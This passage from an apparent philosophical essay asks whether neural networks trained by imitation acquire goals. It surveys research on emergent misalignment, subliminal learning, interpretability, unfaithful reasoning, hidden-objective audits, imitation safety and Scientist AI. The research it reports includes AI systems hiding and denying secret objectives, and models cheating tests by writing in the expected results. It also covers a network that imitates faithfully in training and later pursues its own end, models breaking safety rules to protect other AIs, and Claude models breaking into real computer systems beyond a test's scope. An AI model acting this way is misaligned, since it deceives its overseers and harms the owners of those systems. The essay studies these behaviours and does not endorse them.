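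None of this shows that the models had acquired a lasting hostile end. The GPT-4o model that wrote insecure code still gave mostly ordinary answers. When Betley and colleagues made the insecure code depend on a trigger phrase in the prompt, the hostility appeared only with the trigger. An interpretationist could more easily attribute a hostile end to a character that the network sometimes produces than to the network as a whole.

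### A preference carried by numbers

In Betley and colleagues' experiment, a careful reader could have noticed that the code was bad. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, used training data without even that clue. They instructed a model, the teacher, to love owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. A filter discarded any output containing anything but numbers in the right format. They then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 per cent of the time before this training and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards. Students trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction showed no comparable rise.

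The preference usually failed to pass between a teacher and a student that came from different original models, so the numbers don't seem to contain a message about owls that any reader could learn to decode. Cloud and colleagues prove that if two networks start with the same weights and one of them changes slightly, training the other to match the changed network's outputs, on any inputs, moves its weights in a similar direction. The proof covers one very small training step, so it only partly explains the result.

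Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, traced most of the effect to a small number of tokens at which teachers with different preferences would have written different numbers. Leaving these tokens out of training mostly prevented the transfer. They also found that rewording the prompts was usually enough to suppress the effect.

Naming a favourite animal is at most weak evidence of an end. But the experiment matters for Butlin's claim that an exact copy of an agent's moves is only an interpretation of a list of correct answers. A student that starts from the same weights as its teacher can acquire some of what produced the teacher's answers, including dispositions that the answers don't show. We don't yet know whether it could acquire a goal this way.

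### What decides between the candidates

When the examples fit several ends equally well, other factors determine which one a network learns. Langosco and colleagues tested the effect of the network's own biases by training an agent in a maze where the reward was a yellow diagonal line. They then replaced the line with two objects, a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. Colour and shape had predicted the reward equally well in training, but the agent went for the yellow gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. The researchers expect networks to favour substitutes for the intended end that rely on simple features or provide more frequent feedback.

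Context can overcome such a bias. In another task, Lampinen and colleagues used recordings in which the correct object differed from all the others in colour, shape and texture, so the actions didn't show which difference mattered. They trained networks to copy the same expert and also to predict a short explanation of each result. The network later picked the object with the odd shape if the explanations had mentioned shape, and the one with the odd texture if they had mentioned texture. Like the reason for wanting insecure code, the explanations changed what the network learned from identical actions.

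How much context can help depends on what the network has already learned. Lampinen and colleagues gave Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters and no reward training, a text version of a related task. Its prompt contained four worked examples in which the feature that mattered was always one of two, such as colour or shape. The model could then find the right answer when a third feature, such as texture, mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning. Four examples can't teach a network what texture is, so they worked only because the model had already learned about textures, experiments and explanations from other text.

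The maze robot has no such background. It started with random weights and received only pictures and turns, so its end, if it has one, depends mostly on what its network picks up most easily. A bright green lamp is a likely candidate. By the time developers fine-tune a language model, however, it can already continue text by many different people. A few thousand demonstrations may then mainly make some of these characters more likely than others, rather than create an end, and developers who check only the demonstrated answers may not see which ones.

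## Does opacity rule out ends, or only hide them?

Suppose the engineers search every weight in the maze network and find nothing they recognise as a goal. They could conclude that the network has no end, because nobody wrote one into it, or that they can't tell what its end is, because nobody can read its rule. People often treat these as the same conclusion, though the second is about the engineers' knowledge rather than the network.

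*The Ethics of Deep Learning AI and the Epistemic Opacity Dilemma*, a 2020 post on the Blog of the APA, claims that deep learning systems usually have "no internally introspectable model or representation" of what their data are about, so they can't work out what would happen if a doctor changed a patient's medicine. It also claims that people can't analyse the trained layers of these systems, even with full physical access to them. But people who can't analyse the layers are poorly placed to say that they contain no models. The post's main reason for saying so is that training only fits curves to data, which describes how engineers make a network and leaves open what it contains.

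Researchers have since found models in networks of this kind. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, discusses a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on moves from the board game Othello. They used probes to read from its internal activity which tiles were on which squares. When they changed the activity for a black tile on square e4 to the activity for a white one, the network made moves that suited a white tile. Nobody had written a model of the board into the network. Such a model is more like a belief than an end, but if a network couldn't have ends because nobody wrote them in, it shouldn't have had a model of the board either.

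### A goal that nobody can read

The hand-written maze planner shows why an unreadable rule can still contain an end. Suppose the dock is in column 9, row 4, and the program stores those two numbers. A programmer could instead store 22 (2 × 9 + 4) and 13 (9 + 4). The steering part of the program would recover the column as 22 − 13 and the row as 2 × 13 − 22, and the robot would drive exactly as before. The programmer could then mix these numbers with thousands of others and undo the mixing only when the program needs them. If she lost her notes, even she might not be able to find the dock's location by reading the program.

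The scrambled numbers still stand for the dock in the sense that changing them in the right combination redirects the robot. Replacing 22 and 13 with 16 and 11, for example, sends it to column 5, row 6. If the planner had a represented end before the scrambling, it still has one. Training can produce similar scrambling without anybody intending it, because the loss depends only on a network's outputs, and many arrangements of its internal numbers give the same outputs.

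A readable rule, for its part, may contain no end. "Turn left at every wall" fits on one line and mentions no destination.

People can also get better at reading a network without the network changing. If opacity ruled out ends, a network could acquire an end just because somebody published a better tool for reading it.

For interpretationists, opacity gives observers more reason to attribute ends to a network, because Dennett recommended the intentional stance for systems whose inner workings observers can't read.

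### Which kind of opacity remains

The word "opaque" covers at least three problems. In *How the Machine "Thinks"*, Jenna Burrell (2016) distinguished deliberate secrecy, a lack of technical training, and the opacity that specialists still face when they have full access. The third arises because machine learning adjusts very many values at once, in a way that doesn't match how people reason. Publishing the maze network's weights would end most of the secrecy, though its makers might still withhold the recordings, and hiring a specialist would make up for the lack of training. Neither step would change the network's scale or its mismatch with human reasoning.

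In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) defines a process as opaque to a person at a given time if that person doesn't then know everything about it that matters for the knowledge in question. It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all of this. Humphreys thinks most scientific computing is essentially opaque to people because it is too fast and complex for any group of them to follow. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, likewise distinguishes opacity as a property of an AI system from opacity as a feature of the human situation. If opacity depends on who is trying to understand the system, it can't by itself show what the system contains.

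Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* distinguishes three kinds of knowledge that people can lack about a computational system. *Functional transparency* is knowledge of which algorithm a program carries out. *Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code carries it out. *Run transparency* is knowledge of what happened on a particular occasion, including the data and the hardware. For example, cosmic rays can flip stored bits in a telescope carried by a balloon, and nobody could discover that error by studying the code alone.

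With open weights, engineers can record everything a network computes in a given run. Creel accepts that they could trace each neuron's response to a new image, at least in smaller networks. They also know the algorithm that trained the network, but they lack functional transparency about the algorithm it learned. Given enough time, the maze robot's engineers could repeat by hand the calculation that produced a left turn and still not know whether the network had used something like a map or a collection of associations.

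Humphreys suggested that a computation would become transparent if it ran slowly enough for a person to examine each step. Creel replies that the examination might take longer than a lifetime, and that somebody who understood every step might still not see how the steps work together. Humphreys himself quotes a remark by the physicist Steven Weinberg that helps to explain the second problem. A record of every molecule in a glass of water would be "a mountain of computer tape", and a reader wouldn't recognise turbulence or temperature in it. An end may likewise be visible only in a description that groups many small steps together.

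### Reasons that an agent could state

A better argument that opacity matters concerns what the system itself can access. In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that intentional actions are those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for a reason. Suppose a neighbour asks a woman why she is pumping water, and she says she is filling the tank. The neighbour tells her that the tank is already full, and she stops. She can stop for that reason because she knows what the pumping was for.

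This argument holds that an agent acts for an end only if it could state the end, compare it with others and give it up. A trained network turns a picture into a steering command through learned associations, which resembles a practised person's fast intuition. A chess master may see a promising move at once without being able to say how, but can then check it by slower reasoning and reject it. The maze robot has no part that could check its turns or that has access to what a turn is for.

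Like Keshet's argument about commitment, this argument counts against the robot having an end of its own, but not against it having a represented end. It also doesn't depend on whether outsiders can read the system. A machine could compare and revise its ends by a process that no engineer understood, just as people did for thousands of years before anyone knew about neurons. And readable rules, such as the ethical ones in Kim, Hooker and Donaldson's hybrid method, don't guarantee that the reasons are the machine's own.

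Language models complicate the argument because they can state reasons and change their answers in response to objections. Critics can reply that networks lack the kind of structure needed to reason about ends, or that the reasons a model states aren't the ones that produce its answers.

### Recombining the parts of a thought

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made the best-known argument about structure in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property *systematicity* and explained it by supposing that thoughts have parts that keep their meaning when rearranged. A network of associations could learn one thought without the other, so such a network doesn't explain why people can always think both. They argued that if a network did turn out to be systematic, it would merely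 be a way of building a system of symbols.

Systematicity matters for revising an end. A robot that could consider "go to the dock because its lamp is lit" should also be able to consider "leave the dock because its lamp is dark". If each thought were a separate association, the robot could not use what it learned about the lamp being dark to reconsider going to the dock.

Early tests of modern networks supported Fodor and Pylyshyn. In *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018), Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni taught networks commands such as "walk twice", and the word "jump" on its own. The networks almost always failed on combinations such as "jump twice". In 2023, Lake and Baroni trained a transformer on many small tasks in which word meanings kept changing. It learned to interpret new combinations about as well as people do, but still failed on kinds of generalisation that its training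 hadn't covered.

The later result refutes the claim that ordinary networks can't learn to be systematic. Fodor and Pylyshyn could answer that this network had learned to implement symbols. In that case, the network had the structure they asked for, and nobody had to write it down or be able to read it.

How far language models have it is less clear. Chalmers discusses work by Jiahai Feng and colleagues, who found that a model can link its representations of a name and a country, so that a probe can read off the proposition that Greg lives in Italy. In another experiment he describes, researchers edited a model called GPT-J to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised travellers who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But when a prompt began "Rome has a tower called", it didn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower". The fault may lie in the model, or the edit may have changed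 only one of several places where the model stores the fact.

### What people know about their own reasons

If acting for an end required an accurate account of what caused the action, people would often fail too. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking passers-by which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly everyone denied that it had played a part. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by working out what would plausibly have caused it, much as an observer would.

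When a judge explains a sentence, people expect her to give reasons and don't ask for a description of her brain. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and colleagues argue that it is unfair to demand much more of a machine, and that the demand may come from overestimating how transparent people are. They are discussing what the public should require of decisions, but the comparison also applies to ends. Nobody can read the rules behind people's decisions either, so if an unreadable rule could serve no end, people would have no ends.

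The computer scientist Judea Pearl, quoted on the Blog of the APA, says we can forgive our poor understanding of human brains "because our brains work the same way", which lets us communicate with and teach one another. This similarity makes other people's ends easier for us to guess than a machine's. But having ends doesn't depend on the similarity, since an octopus hunts crabs with a nervous system very different from ours.

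A defender of statable reasons can still reply to the stockings experiment. The shoppers were wrong about why they had picked a particular pair, but right that they were trying to pick the best one. Perhaps an agent needs to know only its end, and can be wrong about the other causes of its choice. The test for a language model would then be whether it can report what it is aiming at.

### Asking the model

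Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Chalmers calls this text "pre-interpreted" because it already comes in sentences, which may mention goals. He also warns that it is often unfaithful, meaning it misdescribes the process that produced the answer, and that it probably omits a great deal. He cites Miles Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 gave models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always A. The models began to favour A on new questions but gave other reasons for their choices, like the people who chose the stockings on the right.

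Models trained specifically to reason do somewhat better. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) put hints into questions and looked at cases in which a hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. A hint takes little reasoning to follow, so a model can use it without writing anything about it. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) found that models had much more trouble hiding what they were doing when the task was too hard to complete without written steps.

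A hint is only an influence on an answer, but *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) tested whether a model would report an objective. Li and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 an ordinary task and a second one that it was told to keep secret. In one case, it had to book flights for a group of visitors using only American Airlines, although other airlines were far cheaper. In another, it had to plan a day trip and share the user's location with an outside address. Across four such tasks, the model achieved the secret objective 45 to 100 per cent of the time. When Li and colleagues asked it directly whether it had a hidden objective, it never admitted to one.

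They then fine-tuned the model on 770 short conversations about school subjects. In half of them, the assistant gave a wrong answer and admitted it when the user asked. None of the conversations mentioned secret objectives. Afterwards, the model almost always admitted to having a secret objective when it had one, and almost never claimed to have one when it didn't. It revealed between 28 and 100 per cent of the details, depending on the task. But it was about as likely as before to carry out the secret objective.

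A defender of statable reasons can point out that the model could probably have stated its objective all along, and denied having it because it was instructed to. That seems right, and it means a model's denial is poor evidence that it has no hidden end. The test was also easy in an important respect, because the objective was written in the prompt. A model that acquired an end from examples would have no such sentence to repeat.

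### Searching for a planted objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to have the objective of exploiting flaws in how its answers were scored, and to conceal that objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what they were looking for, and three of them found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). It was already shaping the model's answers while it was still hidden from the investigators.

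Sheshadri and colleagues tested which tools make such a search succeed. They planted 14 behaviours in 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Some were habits, such as flattering the user or becoming more excitable as a conversation went on. Others were closer to ends, such as secretly trying to make users emotionally attached. Half the versions learned their behaviour by imitating conversations that demonstrated it, and the other half from invented documents that described it. The team then trained all the versions not to admit to their behaviour.

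An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was hidden. It succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary conversation alone, and in 58 per cent with the best tool. That tool used another model to write many fragments of text for the target model to continue outside the usual chat format, where the target was more likely to reveal what it had learned.

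Tools that read or altered internal activity did worse than this. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned from documents and had received the weaker training against confession, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on models that had received the stronger training. Models that had learned by imitation were generally harder to investigate. Investigators succeeded only 22.2 per cent of the time, on average across the tools, with imitation-trained models that had also received the stronger training, compared with 51.3 per cent for the easiest group.

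The details suggest that part of the difficulty was in interpreting what the tools found. One model had learned to cheat on programming problems by writing in the expected test results. A *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks activity down into features much as a transcoder does, found features for the format of competitive programming problems. The investigator saw these but asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of checking for that kind of cheating. The same tool did help in another case, where it found features for AI regulation. The investigator identified a bias against such regulation in 8 of 16 runs with the tool and 1 of 16 without it, but in 15 of 16 with prompting tools.

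These figures depend on a fairly small investigator model, and a more capable one might do better with the same clues. Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than ends that arise gradually in training, because fine-tuning for a narrow purpose changes a small, recognisable part of a network.

Another approach is to infer a model's objective from its behaviour. Many objectives can fit the same behaviour, so *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) presents a method that returns a range of possible objectives with a probability for each. The range narrows as evidence accumulates, and the method flags prompts for which the inferred objective is unreliable. This is a reasonable way to handle the ambiguity, but it does not examine the network's internal workings.

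### What single neurons reveal

For several years, most interpretability researchers thought that individual neurons were the wrong units to study. One neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, for example, seemed to respond both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was *superposition*, in which a network with too few neurons to give each concept its own uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore built tools such as sparse autoencoders to separate the concepts.

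Nick Cammarata, who helped establish this picture, now thinks it was mostly a misreading, and argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that neurons usually group things for a reason. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the neuron for cats and cars was responding to a V shape that they share. In a language model, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it mixed unrelated things.

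Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its design. The share of neurons in its last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99 to 100 per cent. In the language model Qwen3-32B, preliminary checks suggested that about 90 per cent of *neuron poles* (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job. Cammarata presents all this as a working hypothesis and notes that the percentage depends on what counts as one job.

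Research at Anthropic gives similar evidence. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the same word, "John", in two unrelated contexts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

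Even if individual neurons can be read, the network as a whole can't yet be. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, found that only a small share of neurons matter at any moment. When a Qwen model kept only about 8 per cent of the neurons in the parts it was using, its loss rose by 2.9 per cent. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same rise in loss in 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many for each token as the smallest, which leaves far more to read for anyone trying to follow its reasoning.

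Other researchers doubt that the essay changes much. Newsroom America reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that less than 0.01 per cent of leading models' inner workings are understood. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 per cent could both be roughly right, because they measure different things. Knowing what each neuron does is closer to what Creel calls structural transparency, and may still leave the learned algorithm unknown.

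*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, although they were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text. Most of the methods it examined for making a model forget hazardous knowledge seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. If a model doesn't show some knowledge in its answers, that is therefore weak evidence that its weights no longer contain it.

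### From concepts to attitudes

Suppose researchers could label every neuron in the maze network, and one of them represented the dock. That neuron might be active because the robot sees the dock, expects to see it, is heading for it or is avoiding it. Chalmers makes this point about language models. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model may be representing an instruction to kill humans or not to kill them. Even identifying a complete proposition isn't enough to show what the model aims at, because a model can represent a war as something that has happened or as something to bring about.

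He therefore proposes *propositional interpretability*, which aims to identify a system's attitudes to propositions. These attitudes include belief, desire and intention, as well as the simpler states that people call models and goals when they talk about machines. Including the simpler states lets him avoid the question of whether machines have minds. The long-term aim is *thought logging*, which means keeping a running record of a system's most relevant attitudes.

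Chalmers finds that the methods available in early 2025 fall well short of this. Researchers train a probe on examples whose right answers they already know. They can know whether there is a black tile on e4, but to train a probe for goals they would need to know the system's goals in advance. Sparse autoencoders don't need such labels, but they mostly find concepts. A feature that is active when a model flatters people might represent a goal of flattering them, or it might just accompany the flattery. The "rabbit" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku come closer to representing an aim, but they concern a single line of verse.

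One way to identify an attitude is to see how the system uses the state. Chalmers gives the example of a thermostat that represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of 70. Somebody who found the two numbers without knowing how the device worked couldn't tell which was which, but could find out by changing them. Raising the stored reading from 60 to 75 switches the heating off, while raising the goal from 70 to 75 keeps it on for longer.

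The maze robot is a harder case, because changing a belief and changing a goal could send it the same way. Suppose researchers alter a state in its network, and the robot drives to the north corner instead of to the dock. They may have given it a new destination, or it may still be looking for the dock but have a false belief about where the dock is. To tell these apart, they could put the real dock in view of the robot's camera on the way. They probably changed a belief if the robot turns towards the dock, and a goal if it drives past and stops in the corner.

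## What each view implies for alignment

*Alignment* is the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. How developers should do this depends partly on where a system's ends come from. If Butlin and Sutton are right that fitting a network to examples gives it no ends, the maze robot may crash into things, but it won't work against its makers. On this view, the more serious danger begins when engineers train a system on reward.

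### Copying as a safety strategy

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered this possibility in *How common is imitation?* (2016). He pointed out that much of the machine learning of the time was imitation, though it wasn't called that. Image classifiers copied the people who had labelled the pictures, and translation programs copied translators. He didn't expect such systems to become dangerous as they grew. He thought copying "may simply stop working" on harder tasks, so developers would replace it or add something to it. Developers have since added to it by training many language models on reward after imitation.

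The safety case is simplest for a system that predicts what its user would do and does that, which Christiano calls a "copycat" in *Against mimicry*. The user first does the work by controlling the machine remotely, so that the recorded examples contain only actions the machine can take. If the task is too hard for a person, the machine can copy a person who has help from an earlier AI system. A perfect copycat "never does anything you wouldn't do", so it would not plot to take over the world unless its user would. Even a poor copycat might be safe in this respect because, as *Act based agents* points out, a system needs only the vaguest understanding of people to guess that killing the user isn't something the user would do.

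Christiano nevertheless concludes that the strategy has a serious flaw, because machines can rarely copy people exactly. In his example, a person stacks blocks in about three seconds in 95 per cent of attempts and knocks the pile over in the rest. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does. Stacking slowly never matches what the person did, while knocking the pile over every time matches it in 5 per cent of attempts. The imitation loss also favours knocking the pile over, because each quick success in the recordings adds a large amount that the robot can't reduce, while each failure adds −log π(fail), which is 0 if the robot fails every time. The best copy under this loss is therefore a robot that never stacks anything, even though the engineers wanted emulation.

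*Mimicry and meeting halfway* proposes a fix in which the person adapts to the machine. A second AI system, the evaluator, looks at attempts at the task and guesses whether the person or the robot made each one. The robot's training rewards it for passing as the person. The person always completes the task but tries to pass as the robot, and so might learn to stack slowly. The game doesn't score the robot for its effects on the outside world, so training gives it no reason to scheme. However, the robot learns only what it and the person can do in the same way. If the person can only walk and the robot can only crawl, the robot won't learn to move at all.

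Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced imitator of people would probably not cause human extinction. No person has ever gained control over all of humanity, and very few would let humanity die out if they did. A system that did both would be a very poor imitation of a person, and training pushes systems away from such errors.

Most of Cohen and Hutter's paper answers arguments that a planner inside the network could take control. In one version, adapted from an argument by Hubinger and colleagues, the planner copies people faithfully during training so that its weights won't change, then pursues its own end after release. Cohen and Hutter reply that nothing the planner did in training affected the world outside the calculation, so it has no reason to believe in a lasting world where it could later pursue that end. They add that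 its only useful job in training would be to approve the output of whatever part of the network really imitates people. "A rock could do that," they write, so training would tend to put those weights to better use. They don't consider this reply conclusive.

They also distinguish the planning people do, which is competent but a bit lazy, from planning that would seize every available resource to make success more certain. An imitator needs only the first kind to predict people. It could still represent ends. The maze network could steer to the operators' dock, and a language model could continue somebody's plan, but each would pursue its end about as hard as a person would.

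Commenting on an online post of Cohen and Hutter's paper, one reader objected that nobody has ruled the world because nobody has been able to, so we can learn little from this about what people would do with that power. Another pointed out that some extremists want most or all of humanity to die. The first objection does little to weaken the claim about extinction, since few people would want that even if they could cause it. But it does weaken the case for trusting a very powerful imitator to leave people in charge.

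The argument also assumes that the imitation stays accurate in new situations. The network that learned to brake when its brake light was on fitted the recordings well but drove badly. An imitator that fails this way is more likely to cause an accident, possibly a fatal one, than to take over the world.

Cohen and Hutter conclude that regulators should restrict agents that plan over the long term and could treat imitation learners more lightly. Leading assistants are generally trained with rewards, so few would benefit from the lighter treatment.

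### When the examples bring ends with them

If ends are internal states that imitation can produce, training a system without reward doesn't make it safe. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that a language model trained on human writing imitates agents, and that agents have goals. A prompt may lead the model to write as someone who would want to stay alive or gain more freedom, and the model may then produce words that serve this aim, although nobody mentioned it. Developers can't anticipate every prompt, so they can't check every character the model might produce.

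Michael Cohen is an author of both this paper and the defence of imitation. The two are compatible, because a system could deceive its users or resist shutdown without coming close to causing extinction. But they differ in emphasis. Bengio and colleagues don't think copying people keeps a system's abilities at a human level. A model learns from the writing of a vast number of people, can use search programs far faster than a person, and can run as millions of copies that exchange information quickly. An ordinary wish to survive might be much more dangerous in such a system than in a person.

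Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, suggest that imitated drives could explain some recent misbehaviour, especially misbehaviour that doesn't serve the user's goal. Their example is a model that breaks safety rules to protect other AI systems. This is a conjecture, and reward training could also have contributed. Testing base models for the same behaviour would help separate the two explanations.

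The 2025 paper proposes building a "Scientist AI", which would explain observations and estimate probabilities without pursuing any goal. It could suggest hypotheses to researchers or serve as a *guardrail* that checks the actions other AI systems propose. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) works out the design of the Scientist AI's central part, the predictor.

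Bengio and colleagues would train the predictor on a fixed set of data and never score it on the effects of its answers after release. They consider this a safety feature. Sutton cited much the same property of pretraining when he denied that predicting tokens is a goal. Ordinary pretraining already has most of this property, but Bengio and colleagues think it still passes human drives on to the system, so they also want to change what the system learns from.

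Suppose a company has written that its product is safe. A language model learns to continue such text. The predictor's data would instead record that the company made this statement on a certain date. "The product is safe" would be a separate statement, and the predictor would estimate its probability from all the evidence. It would likewise treat a character's plea to stay switched on as evidence about whoever wrote it. The new design also aims to separate prediction from action, which were the same thing in the maze network. Ordinary program code, which people can inspect, would do any planning. The predictor would estimate how much each proposed action raised the probability of a specified harm, and the code would block the action if the increase was above a set limit.

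Bengio and colleagues prove an upper limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

They group the predictors that could exist before training by the loss each would have. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. They expect R to be tiny, because a predictor could let a complicated harmful plan through only by underestimating the danger on many related questions in a coordinated way. They expect C to be small because nothing in training rewards harm.

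These are reasons for optimism about R and C, but they don't measure either, and C is more doubtful. Language models learned to prepare for rhymes although nobody scored them on planning, so training can favour structures that its designers didn't ask for. Preparing for a rhyme does reduce the loss, though, and Bengio and colleagues can reply that coordinated deception wouldn't. They concede that the network might still contain beliefs it couldn't express in sentences, and they haven't yet specified an algorithm for turning ordinary text into the records they need. The guarantee doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or the safety of an agent built around the predictor.

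An outside critique, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), argues that a Scientist AI used as a guardrail can't reliably block every harmful prompt to a more powerful agent, and that if the two are equally capable, there is little reason to use the untrusted agent. Lu and Bengio would make the predictor one of several overlapping safeguards, so an occasional miss need not be disastrous. But that means giving up the hope that an honest predictor would be enough protection on its own.

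### Shaping a character and testing it

For an interpretationist, a system is aligned if a good end predicts its behaviour in every situation that matters, and there is no hidden end to look for. Developers who take this view would try to shape the system's behaviour, or the character the network usually writes, and then test it as widely as they can.

Developers can shape a model's character by training it on written principles, such as those in Anthropic's constitution. In a method Anthropic described in 2022, a model drafts an answer, criticises it against a principle and rewrites it. Developers fine-tune the model to imitate the rewritten answers. A model then judges which of two answers fits the principles better, and developers use these judgements to set the reward in a further stage of training.

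A thousand examples of polite refusals fit many different ends, including a wish to avoid work. Adding a stated principle might narrow these down, as explanations did in Lampinen and colleagues' experiment. But a model that can state a principle, as Gemini did for Harry's oven, doesn't necessarily act on it.

Interpretationists hold that only a model's behaviour can show which principle it is following. This approach is weak because nobody can test every situation. For example, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-4o model that was hostile on subjects other than code, and a developer who tested only the code it wrote would have missed this.

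### Wrong ends and unsteady ones

Testing for a bad end works best if the system fails in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked how often it does. A model that pursued a wrong goal would make consistent errors, whereas a model with no stable goal would make scattered ones. They gave models the same task at least 30 times in most of their experiments, and divided the error into two parts:

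error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and *variance* is how much its results differ from one another. They call the share of the error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*.

Suppose two models attempt a programming task many times, and two tests check each attempt. Model A always passes the first test and always fails the second. Model B passes each test half the time, at random. Counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, both have an average squared error of 0.5. All of A's error is bias, so its incoherence is 0. B's average on each test is 0.5 when it should be 1, so its squared bias is 0.25. The other 0.25 of its error is variance, so its incoherence is 0.5.

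Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. When the researchers divided the answers to each question into longer and shorter ones, the longer ones were much more incoherent, although about as accurate, so the trend isn't only due to harder tasks taking longer. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though this last trend was noisy.

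In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues used imitation alone. They wrote a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface, and trained transformers of different sizes to predict its steps. The trained networks then had to continue from their own steps. Larger networks ended closer to the lowest point, and as size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it steadily over many steps. This somewhat supports the idea that copying a planner can pass on its aim, although they did not look for an internal state that represented the lowest point.

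The researchers expect failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Developers can reduce scattered errors by averaging several attempts. With o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. But averaging can't undo an action an agent has already taken, such as deleting a file.

Scattered results don't prove that a system has no stable end, just as a tired driver who wants to get home may take a different wrong turn every night. The measure can also miss some disorder, because a program that fails the same test in a new way each time counts as consistent. More importantly, the tasks had clear right answers, and the researchers believe the models' training had aimed at the right thing. They warn that if developers reward the wrong thing, consistent errors could dominate as models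 improve. They therefore recommend more research on badly specified goals.

### A case from practice

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model had to find secret information on a practice target. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a set-up error had left the connection open. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours. In July, Anthropic had described three of the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the systems were simulated. It now says it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about what the models believed from what they wrote.

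The assessment identifies two faults, *recklessness*, which is a willingness to risk harm to finish the task, and *biased reasoning*, which is interpreting the evidence in whatever way lets the model continue. The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model single pieces of evidence from the run, and the copies judged 79 per cent of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the run itself, the model clearly made that judgement in about 1 per cent of its steps. Anthropic found no coordination between models, no attempt to hide what they had done and no goal beyond the assigned task.

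For an interpretationist, the last finding matters most. The models are best described as wanting to finish the exercise and giving too little weight to the people they might harm. Assuming they secretly wished to cause damage would predict their behaviour badly. The weight a model gave to those people also depended on what it had read last. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 to stay within the systems named in the task, the model stopped in 90 per cent of reruns if the reminder came immediately before its next step, but in only 40 per cent if it came three steps earlier.

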